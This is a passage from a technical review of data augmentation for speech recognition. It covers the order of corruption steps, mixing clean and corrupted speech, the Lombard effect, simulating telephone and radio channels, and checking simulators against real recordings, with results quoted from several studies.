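The uniform distribution, s = u, gives the same guarantee wherever the target lies, so it is a natural choice for a team that doesn't know its target. Xie and colleagues chose it because it worked best on noisy speech in a trial where they generated 50,000 clips and trained on them. The published comparison uses NOIZEUS sentences at an SNR of 0 decibels. These sentences are also among the final test sets, so the final result on them may slightly overstate performance.

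They then discarded every clip with a WER above 70%, because they found that such clips made training unstable. This removed mostly severe clips, so the training distribution was no longer uniform. The filter automates the precaution of listening to the worst examples, and it might have prevented the harm that Pranida and colleagues saw at -20 decibels. However, a person may have been able to understand some of the clips that the recogniser couldn't transcribe, and a recogniser has most to learn from those. The meeting-room team could listen to a sample of its rejected clips before deleting them.

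### The order of operations

Real speech passes through the room before it reaches the microphone, and through the device before any network carries it. Hirsch and Finster (2005), in *The simulation of realistic acoustic input scenarios for speech recognition systems*, built a tool that covers most of this path, from hands-free speech in a room with background noise to a mobile phone network with transmission errors. A generator that follows the same path works in this order:

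1. Warp the voice or change its speed.
2. Convolve the speech with the RIR for the talker's position, and each localised noise with the RIR for its own position.
3. Scale the noises and add them to the speech.
4. Apply the effects of the device, such as its frequency response, volume setting and clipping.
5. Apply the effects of transmission, such as reduced bandwidth, compression and lost packets.

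Some generators add the noise before the echo. *From Continuous to Discrete* (2025) describes one for speech enhancement, and *Towards Robust Speech Representation Learning for Thousands of Languages* (2024) does the same in training a large multilingual speech model, giving simplicity as the reason. With speech x, noise n and RIR h, the two orders give

$$(x+n)*h = x*h + n*h \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad x*h + n$$

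In the version on the left, the noise passes through the talker's own RIR, as though it came from the talker's position. Noise recorded in a real room already contains echo, so this adds echo a second time. The SNR also stays close to its value at the mouth, whereas a real talker who moves away from the microphone becomes quieter relative to the noise. It is unclear how much this harms recognition, but the harm may be small for steady noise, which sounds much the same with or without echo.

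Ordering mistakes later in the chain can produce sounds that no device would record. Suppose a microphone clips at a level of 1, and at some instant the speech is at 0.9 and the noise at 0.3. The microphone outputs 1, but a generator that clips the speech before adding the noise outputs 1.2. A lost packet silences speech and noise together, but if the generator adds noise afterwards, the noise continues through the gap. Adding echo afterwards fills the gap with the tail of the previous word.

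Simulating reduced bandwidth needs the same care. A telephone call sampled at 8 kHz contains nothing above 4 kHz, so if a simulated call has noise above that frequency, the generator added it after the telephone stage. *VoiceFixer* (2021), on restoring damaged speech, warns that if the noise in training always has a different bandwidth from the speech, the network will learn this pattern and fail to remove noise whose bandwidth is similar to that of the speech.

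Volume changes also belong after mixing. *Data augmentation and loss normalization for deep noise suppression* (2020) describes filtering speech and noise separately to imitate their different paths to the microphone, mixing them at the chosen SNR, and then scaling the mixture. Two fixed filters applied to the whole mixture can go in either order, because convolution gives the same result either way. The order does matter when adding noise or applying anything nonlinear, such as clipping or compression.

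### Which corruptions to combine

Adding noise does little to prepare a recogniser for echo, and speech enhancement systems seem to have a similar limitation. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a contest whose first edition covered noise, echo, clipping and reduced bandwidth. The organisers found that systems generalised badly to other distortions, so they added compression, packet loss and wind noise, and combined up to five distortions in one recording.

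Mega-ASR has seven effects. Three describe how sound travels: distant speech, strong echo and speech behind an obstacle such as a door. The generator never combines these three with each other. The other four are background noise, the coloration from playing speech on one device and recording it on another, electronic distortion and transmission dropout. These four can be combined with each other and with any one of the first three. The rules allow 63 combinations, counting single effects, but the collection uses 54. It leaves out nine of the 18 that combine one of the first three effects with exactly two of the other four.

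Teams copying the recipe should know that combining two effects can remove part of the second. Each effect is a chain of basic operations, and when two effects use the same operation, the program keeps only the first effect's version, except for noise. Distant speech includes a filter that removes high frequencies, so when the program combines it with re-recording, it drops the two filters that give re-recorded speech its thin sound.

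Sharing one severity among all the effects is a more serious restriction. If echo and noise varied independently from mild to severe, their combinations would fill a square, but with a shared severity they lie along its diagonal. Xie and colleagues intended this, because they regard very strong echo with almost no noise as inconsistent. Yet a glass-walled meeting room in the evening has that combination, and a carpeted room beside a building site has the opposite one. The coverage bound gives no guarantee for either room. The collection does include clips with echo and no added noise, and a large network can probably handle some of the combinations between those clips and the diagonal.

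Independent draws, however, rarely make every effect severe at once. With four effects, the chance that all exceed a severity of 0.8 is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, compared with 20% for a shared severity. The meeting-room team could generate half its clips with each method. For any target, M would then be at most twice its value under the better method.

More corruption can make a small recogniser worse. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Streaming Models and Data Augmentation Methods*, trained recognisers on 960 hours of audiobooks with simulated rooms and noise, with and without VTLP applied before the simulation. They tested on VOiCES, which contains audiobook speech played in real rooms and recorded at a distance. VTLP lowered WER from 17.5% to 15.3% for a network that processes the whole sentence in both directions, but raised it by 1.2 to 3.0 points for three networks that process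 speech in one direction only and have fewer than half as many parameters.

### What Mega-ASR gained

Xie and colleagues tested on three established collections, CHiME-4, NOIZEUS and VOiCES. CHiME-4 contains speech in buses, cafés and streets, part of it simulated, and NOIZEUS has eight kinds of noise mixed into read sentences. Average WER over the three fell from 7.93% to 6.70%.

Most of the improvement came in difficult conditions. On CHiME-4, WER fell only from 5.39% to 5.23%. On VOiCES it fell from 8.94% to 7.35%, mostly because of gains at distant microphones with competing sound. In one room with a television playing, WER at the distant microphones fell from 40.4% to 31.2%. With no added sound in the same room, it fell from 10.4% to 8.4%, and in two of the other three rooms the same measure changed by less than 0.1 points.

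Xie and colleagues also built a test with 3,500 simulated clips and 1,500 real ones gathered from the internet and from 16 volunteers. Researchers can use it to compare real and simulated versions of each effect.

| Effect | Real clips, original model (%) | Real clips, Mega-ASR (%) | Simulated clips, original model (%) | Simulated clips, Mega-ASR (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Noise | 7.51 | 6.33 | 9.52 | 8.26 |
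| Distant speech | 2.23 | 2.35 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| Obstacle | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| Strong echo | 10.40 | 8.62 | 14.61 | 12.59 |
| Re-recording | 9.57 | 7.65 | 19.42 | 14.21 |
| Electronic distortion | 1.54 | 1.71 | 3.41 | 3.72 |
| Dropout | 4.16 | 2.59 | 4.19 | 2.62 |
| Mixed | 3.30 | 2.73 | 5.39 | 4.57 |

Errors always changed in the same direction on real and simulated clips, and by fairly similar relative amounts. Errors on dropout fell by about 38% on both, and errors on mixed effects fell by 17% on real clips and 15% on simulated ones. The paper's headline gain of over 30% for combined effects is relative to other systems, not to the model that Mega-ASR started from.

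Recognition did not improve on real distant speech, the condition closest to the meeting-room team's. The original model already made few errors there, so it had little room to improve. If the real clips are evenly divided among the eight rows, each row has fewer than 200, and a difference of 0.12 points amounts to a few words. The VOiCES results suggest that simulation still helps when distant speech is accompanied by a competing sound, as it often is in meetings.

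The agreement between real and simulated clips is weaker evidence for simulation than it looks, because Xie and colleagues tuned the simulation against real recordings. They repeatedly adjusted each effect to resemble those recordings, trained Qwen3-ASR on the output, and checked the result on real speech until the fit was as good as they could make it. A team without target recordings would have to guess at the settings, and its generator may do worse than the one in Mega-ASR.

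The training method also accounts for much of the improvement. Ordinary further training on the simulated clips lowered WER from 8.94% to 8.31% on VOiCES and from 9.45% to 8.79% on NOIZEUS. Training in stages lowered it further, to 7.59% on VOiCES and 8.12% on NOIZEUS. The staged method first adapts the part of the network that processes sound, starting with clips below 30% WER and raising the limit to 50% and then 70%. It then adapts the language part, and finally both parts together.

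The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several transcripts of a clip and training rewards the better ones. This brought WER to 7.35% and 7.64% (the main results give 7.52% for NOIZEUS). The reward emphasises individual words when WER is low and the sentence's overall content when WER is high, because the model tends to omit or invent whole passages when WER is above about 30%. Rewarding low WER alone gave almost no improvement over staged training.

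Ordinary training on the new data therefore produced about two fifths of the total gain. The later steps also used simulated clips, and Xie and colleagues did not try the staged method on other data, so we can't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

### How much speech to leave clean

In their 2021 comparison, Kim and colleagues varied the share of training recordings passed through the simulator. They used two kinds of streaming recogniser, which transcribe while the person is still speaking. MoChA repeatedly selects a short stretch of sound to attend to, while RNN-T combines each moment of sound with a prediction from the text so far. The simulator drew signal-to-noise ratios between 0 and 30 decibels and reverberation times up to 1 second.

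| Share simulated | MoChA, clean (%) | MoChA, VOiCES (%) | RNN-T, clean (%) | RNN-T, VOiCES (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 6.2 | 73.5 | 7.9 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 39.5 | 7.8 | 36.4 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 33.6 | 8.1 | 30.4 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 30.7 | 8.6 | 27.8 |
| 70% | 7.4 | 28.0 | 9.6 | 24.6 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 26.5 | 10.4 | 24.9 |
| 100% | 7.8 | 25.2 | 11.8 | 25.6 |

Adding simulated noise and echo to a tenth of the training recordings achieved at least 70% of the largest error reduction on VOiCES for both models. This agrees with the image experiments, in which networks learned well from rare examples. When more than 70% of the recordings were corrupted, RNN-T got worse on both clean and distant speech, while MoChA kept improving on distant speech. The remaining "clean" recordings had no added noise or echo, but their voices were warped.

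Training on simulated corruption doesn't always make recognition of clean speech worse. The bidirectional network's error rate on clean speech also fell, from 4.4% to 4.2%, when 70% of its training recordings went through the simulator. This network processes the end of a sentence before transcribing the beginning, and it is also larger, so either difference could explain the result.

In *Improving Noise Robustness of an End-to-End Neural Model for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Balam, Huang and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern when they continued training an existing recogniser. They varied the share of training recordings with added echo and tested on audiobook sentences re-recorded in real rooms. In a large room, WER was 29.2% without echo in training, 18.4% with echo in 30% of recordings and 17.5% with echo in all of them, so the 30% share gave over nine tenths of the improvement.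 WER on the clean originals rose only from 3.9% to 4.0% at the 30% share, but to 72.9% when every training recording had echo.

That collapse is probably specific to their set-up, since Kim and colleagues' streaming models lost less than four points on clean speech when every recording went through the simulator. Still, keeping some clean speech has so little downside that there is no good reason to risk a collapse by corrupting every recording. For their final model, Balam and colleagues corrupted 20% of the recordings with noise or echo and a further share with telephone and audio compression. The model's WER was 17.6% in the large room and 4.0% on the clean originals.

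Likhomanenko and colleagues added noise with a probability of 0.4 and echo with a probability of 0.2. If the draws are independent, 48% of recordings stay unaltered and 8% get both. For the meeting-room team 8% seems low, because every recording from its table microphone will contain both. A reasonable starting point is to leave a third to a half of the speech clean and add both noise and echo to most of the rest. A small streaming recogniser may need a larger share of clean speech.

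Another option is to keep both the original recogniser and the further-trained one. Mega-ASR's further training raised WER on LibriSpeech, the standard audiobook collection, from 1.62% to 1.78% on the clean test set and from 3.40% to 3.57% on the harder one. On European Parliament recordings, it raised WER from 6.25% to 7.44%. Xie and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to send clean recordings to the original model and the rest to Mega-ASR. This brought the three WERs back to 1.63%, 3.37% and 6.26%, with no measurable loss of speed.

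The classifier was over 99.5% accurate on held-out clips, but its degraded examples came from the simulator, so this figure is weak evidence of its accuracy on mildly noisy real recordings. Routing lowered WER further on CHiME-4, to 5.00%, but raised it on NOIZEUS from 7.52% to 7.90%. The average over the three noisy collections barely changed, at 6.76%.

### What corruption adds to pretrained recognisers

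The streaming models were trained only on 960 hours of audiobooks, so simulation gave them their first exposure to noise and echo. Many teams now start with a recogniser already trained on a wide variety of recordings. *Mind the Gap* (Polok, Medennikov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much adding noise and echo to the training data still helps such a system recognise conversations. The team built a simulator that arranges single-speaker recordings into conversations, with pauses, interruptions and short responses such as "mm-hm".

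They trained two systems. DiCoW, which is based on Whisper, transcribes each speaker in a conversation, and in the tests it was given the times at which each person spoke. Sortformer does diarisation, which means working out who spoke when. Its error rate is the total time for which it misses speech, detects speech that isn't there or assigns speech to the wrong person, as a share of speaking time. The conversations in this comparison consisted of audiobook speech.

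| Added to simulated conversations | DiCoW, average WER (%) | Sortformer, average diarisation error (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 14.0 | 26.1 |
| Noise | 13.7 | 24.6 |
| Echo | 14.3 | 24.3 |
| Noise and echo | 13.8 | 22.2 |

On distant recordings of Mandarin meetings, adding noise alone to the training data raised the diarisation error from 36.8% to 38.1%, while adding both noise and echo lowered it to 22.9%. This also suggests that noise cannot substitute for echo.

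For recognition, the average WER hardly changed, but results on individual test sets moved in opposite directions. Adding noise and echo lowered WER from 30.3% to 28.0% on one set of office meetings but raised it from 30.7% to 32.5% on the distant microphone in AMI. Polok and colleagues attribute the small average effect to Whisper's pretraining, which already made it robust to noise and echo. This is plausible, but Sortformer also started from a pretrained network, so the task probably matters too. Echo blurs the moment when one person stops and another starts, which a diarisation system needs to locate precisely.

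Turn-taking and the choice of source recordings had larger effects on recognition. Polok and colleagues used headset speech from the office meetings as their source and changed only how often speakers paused, interrupted or overlapped. When every kind of transition had the same probability, WER on those meetings was 24.8%. It fell to 22.8% with patterns fitted to telephone conversations, and to 22.1% when the overlap in those patterns was exaggerated. The same exaggeration raised Sortformer's average error from 26.1% to 27.6%, so a team that needs both recognition and diarization may have to generate two training sets.

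Without any added noise or echo, changing the source from audiobooks to AMI headset recordings lowered WER on AMI's distant microphone from 30.7% to 18.3%. Combining five sources lowered it to 16.5%, compared with 15.5% after training on real distant recordings from AMI and the office meetings. Polok and colleagues conclude that variety of sources matters more than an exact match. However, the combined set was five times as large as each single-source set and included headset speech from both sets of meetings, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

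Adding noise and echo to the combined set lowered WER on AMI by only another half point, to 16.0%. If the meeting-room team starts with a large pretrained recogniser, it may therefore gain far more from replacing the read sentences in its headset recordings with real conversation than from refining the noise and echo. Noise and echo seem to matter mainly when competing sound is loud or when the same audio also has to train a diarisation system.

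## What the usual simulators leave out

Most of the generators described so far start with calm speech and model only what happens to the sound up to the microphone. In a noisy meeting, people also change how they speak because they hear the noise. If someone joins by telephone, the network alters the sound after the microphone picks it up. A better generator can imitate the network's effect fairly well, but the change in the voice is much harder to imitate.

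### How noise changes the voice

People in noise raise their voices without meaning to, a reflex called the Lombard effect. *Deep-Learning-Based Audio-Visual Speech Enhancement in Presence of Lombard Effect* (Michelsanti, Tan and colleagues, 2019) lists other changes: pitch rises, vowels last longer, the lowest two resonances shift, more of the energy moves to high frequencies, and the lips and jaw move further.

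Talkers respond to how well they hear themselves and to whether the listener seems to understand. *Voice Conversion for Lombard Speaking Style with Implicit and Explicit Acoustic Feature* (2025) uses this point to explain why the Lombard effect varies so much. People can therefore speak differently in a meeting than when dictating alone, even in the same noise.

A generator that adds loud noise to calm speech produces a combination that seldom occurs in real life. It also tends to draw very low SNRs too often. Ordinary conversation has a level of about 60 to 70 decibels, so a calm voice in 80-decibel noise would have an SNR between -20 and -10 decibels. *Effects of Lombard Reflex* (Michelsanti, Tan and colleagues, 2018) cites measurements in which people raised their voices by 3 to 13 decibels in such noise, which puts the real SNR between -17 and 3 decibels. Builders can correct the SNRs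 by changing q, but adjusting the SNR doesn't reproduce the longer vowels and shifted resonances of speech produced in noise.

### What calm speech costs in noise

Both main experiments used the Lombard Grid corpus, in which 54 people each read 50 six-word commands in quiet and again while headphones played noise at 80 decibels. Because the noise was only in the headphones, the microphone recorded clean speech, and researchers could add noise to both versions afterwards.

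In *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) trained recognisers on sound, video of the mouth, or both. They added babble at SNRs from -15 to 6 decibels and tested on speakers who were not in the training data. The usual practice is to train and test on calm speech with added noise. For recognisers that used only sound, this practice overestimated performance at SNRs above -3 decibels and underestimated it at lower SNRs.

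A plausible explanation for the reversal is that Lombard speech is unfamiliar to a recogniser trained on calm speech, which hurts accuracy when the noise is mild. But Lombard speech is also clearer, and in heavy noise that may matter more. The advantage in heavy noise remained when Ma and colleagues scaled both kinds of speech to the same energy, so loudness alone can't explain it. A simulated test can therefore overestimate or underestimate accuracy, and a team can't correct the result by subtracting a fixed amount.

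The video results show the effect of articulation without sound. A lip-reading network trained on calm speech had a WER of 27.8% on Lombard speech filmed from the front, almost the same as its 27.7% on calm speech. Training on Lombard speech lowered the WER on Lombard speech from 27.8% to 25.0% for the front view and from 47.6% to 39.5% for the side view. People evidently move their mouths differently in noise, and a recogniser can learn from that difference if its training data contain it.

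In the 2018 study, Michelsanti and colleagues measured a larger loss for speech enhancement. They trained networks to remove noise using both sound and video, and tested them on Lombard speech at SNRs from -20 to 5 decibels. The network trained on Lombard speech achieved nearly the same estimated quality as the one trained on calm speech did when the SNR was 5 decibels higher. The gap was this large for speakers who were also in the training data, but smaller for new speakers, probably because people differ in how they adapt to noise.

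Training on calm speech instead of Lombard speech lowered scores even less without video, the relevant case for a table microphone. In the 2019 follow-up, networks that used only sound scored 1.35 for estimated quality after training on Lombard speech and 1.28 after training on calm speech, on a scale from about 1 to 4.6. Their estimated intelligibility was 0.448 and 0.423, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. Thirteen listeners also preferred the output of the Lombard-trained networks at an SNR of -5 decibels, but a separate listening test showed only a tendency towards better intelligibility.

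The listening test deserves more weight than the computed scores. *CHiME-9 ECHI* (Sutherland, Kuebert and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which seven teams enhanced real conversations held in noise. The contest's computed measures, including the quality score that Michelsanti and colleagues used, ranked the systems very differently than human listeners did.

All these experiments used networks from 2019 or earlier and a tiny vocabulary. *BERSting at the Screams* (2025) indicates how raised voices affect large recognisers. Actors spoke, shouted and screamed nonsense phrases while their phones lay at various distances.

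| Recogniser | WER, not shouted (%) | WER, shouted (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whisper turbo | 23.3 | 37.4 |
| Whisper medium | 24.2 | 39.8 |
| FastConformer | 31.4 | 52.3 |
| QuartzNet | 50.5 | 83.5 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 61.6 | 94.8 |

Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of speech, made far fewer errors than Wav2Vec2, which was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. But shouting raised every model's error rate by a similar proportion, between 54% and 67%. Large-scale training seems to have made the models better in general without making them especially robust to shouting. The actors shouted on request and often with acted emotion, so the figures probably exaggerate how much errors rise when someone speaks up over a noisy ventilator.

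### Recording and synthesising Lombard speech

*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) describes how Baidu's researchers collected 5,000 hours of read speech from 9,600 people. To induce the Lombard effect, they played loud noise through the readers' headphones during recording. The recordings stayed clean, so the researchers could add any noise later. The system had a WER of 19.1% on Baidu's own noisy test, compared with 30.5% for the best commercial system. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the headphone noise contributed.

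Ma and colleagues provide a better estimate of how much Lombard speech a team needs. Adding a quarter as much Lombard speech as calm speech to the training data closed half the gap between an audio-visual recogniser trained on calm speech and one trained on Lombard speech. The calm data had 50 short sentences from each of 36 speakers, so a quarter is about 450 sentences. At very low SNRs, adding half as much Lombard speech as calm speech closed nearly the whole gap.

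Adding Lombard speech need not harm performance in quiet. In their 2019 enhancement study, Michelsanti and colleagues also tried a mixture of Lombard speech at SNRs up to 5 decibels and calm speech from 10 decibels upwards. In audio-only networks, this raised estimated quality in heavy noise from 1.30 to 1.35 and lowered it in mild noise from 3.16 to 3.13. The mixture made speaking style depend on the noise level, which most generators don't do. A team with both kinds of recording can do the same by drawing the noise level first and then choosing the speech to match.

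Headphones muffle the wearer's own voice, and a person reading alone has no listener who needs to understand them. The Lombard Grid researchers compensated by playing the speaker's voice back at a controlled level and having a listener ask for repeats. Sutherland and colleagues describe a more natural arrangement, in which groups of four people talked around a table while 18 loudspeakers played cafeteria noise at varying levels. This yielded 29 hours of conversation from 190 people, but the noise leaked even into the microphones close to the mouth, and the organisers had to clean those recordings with a neural network. Headphones are therefore better for recording voices to reuse with other noises, but loudspeakers provide a more realistic test.

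Synthetic Lombard speech could reduce the amount of recording needed. Akti and Waibel (2026), in *Synthesizing the Lombard Effect*, built a speech synthesiser with separate controls for vocal effort and clarity of articulation. They compared it with the simplest imitation, making neutral speech louder and slower. That imitation hardly reduced Whisper's errors, while clearer synthetic articulation reduced them consistently. Ten listeners also found the slowed speech unnatural. Whisper did slightly worse at the highest setting for vocal effort, which is consistent with the results for shouting.

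Akti and Waibel aimed to produce speech that people can understand in noise. They used Whisper only to judge the synthetic speech and did not train a recogniser on it. Other recent systems learn from the same limited stock of real examples. *ProLombard* (2026), which converts calm speech into Lombard speech for a chosen noise level, and *Noise-Aware Lombard Speech Synthesis via Flow-GRPO for Intelligibility Optimization* (2026) both rely on Lombard Grid and a Mandarin collection. The two collections contain 88 speakers in total, all reading sentences. A meeting-room team could try such a converter on its headset recordings, but would have to test it on people who are actually talking in noise.

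### Telephone and network channels

A traditional telephone call carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so it loses much of the energy that distinguishes sounds such as "s" and "f". The phone may also reduce the difference between loud and quiet sounds (dynamic-range compression). Separately, a speech codec compresses the data, discarding detail to save capacity. The network then sends the result in packets, and a lost packet can leave a gap in the audio.

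These effects interact. Suppose someone's words are 12 decibels louder than the room noise in the pauses, and dynamic-range compression begins exactly at the noise level. A compression ratio of 6:1 shrinks the difference to 2 decibels, so the pauses become almost as loud as the words. If a generator adds the room noise after compression, the pauses don't become louder in this way.

*TeleASR-Amharic* (Marilign, Molero and colleagues, 2026) bases its telephone simulator for Amharic on faults observed in recordings made over Ethio Telecom's network. The researchers couldn't publish these calls because they contained names, account details and payment discussions. Instead, they had eight people read customer-service dialogues into smartphones in a studio, producing about 31 hours of speech, and then altered it to resemble the real recordings. The table shows results for the recogniser with the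 lowest average WER, a model trained specifically for Amharic.

| Test condition | Main changes | WER (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Studio speech | None | 40.6 |
| "Distant microphone" | Volume lowered by 15 decibels | 40.6 |
| Room noise | Weak noise with slowly varying level | 42.7 |
| "Wideband phone" | 200 to 3,500 hertz, mild dynamic-range compression, weak noise and mains hum | 49.3 |
| Randomised phone | Cut-off frequencies, compression, noise and hum vary | 50.7 |
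| 2G with packet loss | 400 to 2,500 hertz, strong compression, overdrive, heavy noise, one to three gaps | 79.4 |

Two of the simulated conditions lack features one would expect from their labels. The "distant microphone" lowers the volume but adds no echo, which explains why it did no harm. The "wideband phone" passes hardly more of the spectrum than a traditional telephone, so it is weak evidence about calls with better sound.

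The randomised channel was about as difficult for this recogniser as the fixed wideband one. The severe 2G channel nearly doubled the recogniser's WER on the same studio speech, from 40.6% to 79.4%. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, from 23% to 79%, but the 23% comes from a different collection of read speech.

The 2G condition combines reduced bandwidth, distortion and gaps, so it can't show which fault does the most damage. The gaps last 50 to 200 milliseconds and on average remove about 4% of a seven-second recording, if the simulator draws their number and length uniformly. A short gap can still spoil a whole word. Testing each fault separately, then all three together, would help a team decide where to focus its effort.

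Good results on clean speech did not predict good results over the telephone. OmniASR-LLM-7B, a large multilingual recogniser, had the lowest WER on studio speech, at 31.6%, but its WER was 84.3% on the wideband phone. A related model, OmniASR-CTC-7B, had the lowest WER on the 2G channel, at 68.0%.

Marilign and colleagues also trained the Amharic recogniser further on 1,115 hours of speech, passing 10% of the recordings through the telephone simulator. WER on the 2G channel fell from 79.4% to 60.7%. Adding speech alone helped more than adding simulation alone, and applying the simulator to 40% of recordings worked no better than applying it to 10%. On the collection of ordinary read speech, WER rose from 23.2% to 25.8%.

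The training and test channels came from the same set of simulated effects, so this improvement could partly come from training on that simulator's particular effects. Before building the benchmark, Marilign and colleagues tried several recognisers on real calls and saw many errors, but they give no error rates for real calls before or after the extra training. Mega-ASR's gains on real recordings with dropouts are better evidence that simulated network faults can help.

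None of the simulator's steps is an actual speech codec, but a team can add one by encoding and decoding its training speech with the codec software its network uses. The team can also play clean recordings through calls between its own phones and record what arrives at the other end. This captures the combined effects of the codec, lost packets and the phones' own processing, in the right order, without recording anyone's private conversations.

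### Air-traffic radio

Radio speech between pilots and controllers combines an unusual channel with unusual language. *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (Park and Yang, 2026) studies the tower at Daytona Beach International Airport in Florida, using 963 transcribed transmissions that total less than an hour. Whisper Large-v3 had a WER of 66.8% on 145 of them. Training it further on 673 others, about 41 minutes of speech, lowered WER to 26.1%.

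They then added 288 synthetic transmissions. A program composed messages using the names of local runways and taxiways along with call signs, and a commercial speech synthesiser read them aloud in several voices. Seven preset audio effects imitated radio transmission, ranging from light filtering to cockpit noise or a clipped microphone. With this addition, WER fell to 21.9%.

That result comes from one training run of each kind. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Park and Yang later repeated the comparison with five seeds under a standardised procedure.

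| Seed | Real only, WER (%) | Real and synthetic, WER (%) | Improvement (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 11 | 24.3 | 24.5 | -0.2 |
| 22 | 25.3 | 22.6 | 2.7 |
| 33 | 23.4 | 23.0 | 0.3 |
| 44 | 25.1 | 23.1 | 2.0 |
| 55 | 24.1 | 24.6 | -0.4 |
| Average | 24.4 | 23.6 | 0.9 |

The synthetic speech gave no clear improvement beyond the variation between seeds. The improvements have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about -0.8 to 2.6 points, and the true benefit could be a couple of points or nothing. The original pair of runs gave an improvement of 4.2 points, but its real-only error rate was higher than in any of the five repeats and its mixed error rate was lower. The change in procedure may account for some of this difference.

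Park and Yang tried to find out which part of the synthetic data mattered by changing one part at a time, but they ran each version only once, so the same caution applies here.

| Synthetic data added to the real transmissions | WER (%) |
|---|---:|
| Full version | 21.9 |
| Less varied phrasing | 22.5 |
| Fewer voices and accents | 25.1 |
| No radio treatment | 25.7 |
| Radio treatment without strong interference | 29.0 |

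The results suggest that the channel simulation mattered most, the voices came next, and the phrasing hardly mattered, but this ranking is uncertain. Removing only the strongest interference did more harm than removing the whole radio treatment, which is hard to explain except as chance or an odd interaction. The full version is also the unusually good run from the original comparison, which makes every alternative look worse. The paper's significance tests don't resolve the uncertainty, because they measure variation between test transmissions, not between training runs.

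Another weakness of the phrasing comparison is that the less varied set also contained many more controllers and fewer pilots. To separate the channel's effect from those of the voices and phrasing, each version would need several seeds and, where possible, the same messages.

A lower WER can also hide important errors. In the original comparison, the recogniser trained only on real speech got 79 of 133 full call signs right, and the one trained with added synthetic speech got 76. The difference is too small to establish harm, but there is no sign that the synthetic speech improved recognition of the words that identify the aircraft.

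Park and Yang did not calibrate the radio treatment to the airport's receivers or background noise, though a better generator could. The way controllers speak is harder to simulate. Park and Yang varied the synthesiser's speaking rate from 0.85 to 1.3 times normal, but acknowledge that this doesn't reproduce the dropped syllables and blended sounds of a hurried controller. Their study also provides little evidence about working without any target data, because every trained model they report used the real transmissions.

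### Detectors of faked voices

Programs that try to tell real voices from computer-generated ones face the same gap between clean training data and the conditions they are used in, and their builders also train them with simulated noise, echo and compression. *Enhancing Anti-spoofing Countermeasures Robustness through Joint Optimization and Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary augmentation with a system that also learns to clean up the speech first. The second system's accuracy was 0.7% to 5.8% higher in various noisy conditions and 1.7% to 2.8% higher with different amounts of echo.

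The researchers used different noise recordings for training and testing, which makes the noise test more credible. But they simulated both the noise and the echo, and they did not test a telephone or network channel that was missing from the training data. A bank therefore can't use the gains to predict how accurate a detector will be on its customers' calls. It would have to measure that accuracy on real and computer-generated voices sent through its own telephone system.

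### Which omissions need recordings of people

A better simulator can repair mainly omissions that affect speech after it has left the mouth. These include reduced bandwidth, codecs, lost packets, clipping and radio interference, which a team can reproduce by passing clean speech through the real equipment or software that behaves like it. A simulator can also reproduce most of the effect of a moving talker by changing the room response as the person walks.

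Simulating changes in how people speak requires recordings of people in the condition, or at least a model fitted to such recordings. These changes include the blended sounds of hurried radio speech, the imprecise articulation of disordered speech and the timing of turns in conversation. The Lombard effect is a partial exception because a generator can correct the loudness by drawing more plausible SNRs, but the changes in articulation still have to come from people who spoke in noise.

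The meeting-room team can make such recordings without the customer. It can invite colleagues to hold ordinary meetings in its office while wearing open headphones that play noise but let them hear each other. This would provide both raised voices and real interruptions, and the generator could then simulate the rooms, the background noise and the telephone line.

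## Checking a simulator against real recordings

The meeting-room team can also use its office recordings to test its generator. It can simulate the same sentences in the same room and check whether a recogniser makes similar errors on the real and simulated versions. Several groups have run this kind of test, and their simulators predicted some things very well and a few badly. Most of the failures had an identifiable cause.

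### The paired test

In a paired test, people speak a set of sentences in the real conditions and read the same sentences in a quiet studio. The generator then adds noise and echo to the studio version. The simplest comparison is between the two WERs. A second comparison asks whether a technique helps equally on both versions. If W₀ is the WER of the basic system and W is the WER after adding the technique, its relative gain is

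$$g = \frac{W_0 - W}{W_0}$$

Suppose a new network lowers WER from 20% to 15% on simulated speech and from 40% to 30% on real speech. The simulated speech is far too easy, but the relative reduction in WER, g, is 25% in both cases, so the team can still use the simulator to choose between networks. Equal WERs on simulated and real speech don't prove that the simulation is realistic, because a simulator that adds too much noise and too little echo can produce the right number of errors by accident.

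### CHiME-3 and its simulated twins

Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, applied both comparisons to CHiME-3. In this collection, 12 people read newspaper sentences to a tablet with six microphones on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside streets. (CHiME-4, which appeared in earlier sections, reuses these recordings.) Every real sentence in the development and test sets has a simulated twin, which the organisers made as follows:

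1. The talker read the same sentence in a soundproof booth.
2. A program estimated the noise in the real recording. It filtered the signal from a microphone near the talker's mouth to match the speech at the tablet, then subtracted the result.
3. A second program tracked the talker's position and delayed the booth speech by the time sound takes to travel straight from the mouth to each tablet microphone.
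4. The organisers added the estimated noise to the delayed speech at the SNR of the real recording.

The twin therefore has nearly the same noise as the original, at the same level. It has no echo, but the real recordings had little, because the tablet was only 20 to 50 centimetres from the mouth. Its six simulated microphones respond identically and never fail, unlike the real microphones.

On the development set, an older, non-neural type of recogniser had almost the same WER on real speech (18.70%) as on simulated speech (18.71%). On the test set, its WER was 33.23% on real speech and 21.59% on simulated speech, and a neural network had similar results, at 33.43% and 21.51%. Vincent and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the test talkers, who were less intelligible in noisy places than in the booth. The development talkers were equally intelligible in both. Only 12 talkers were divided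 among the three sets, so a few individuals can determine whether a simulator looks accurate.

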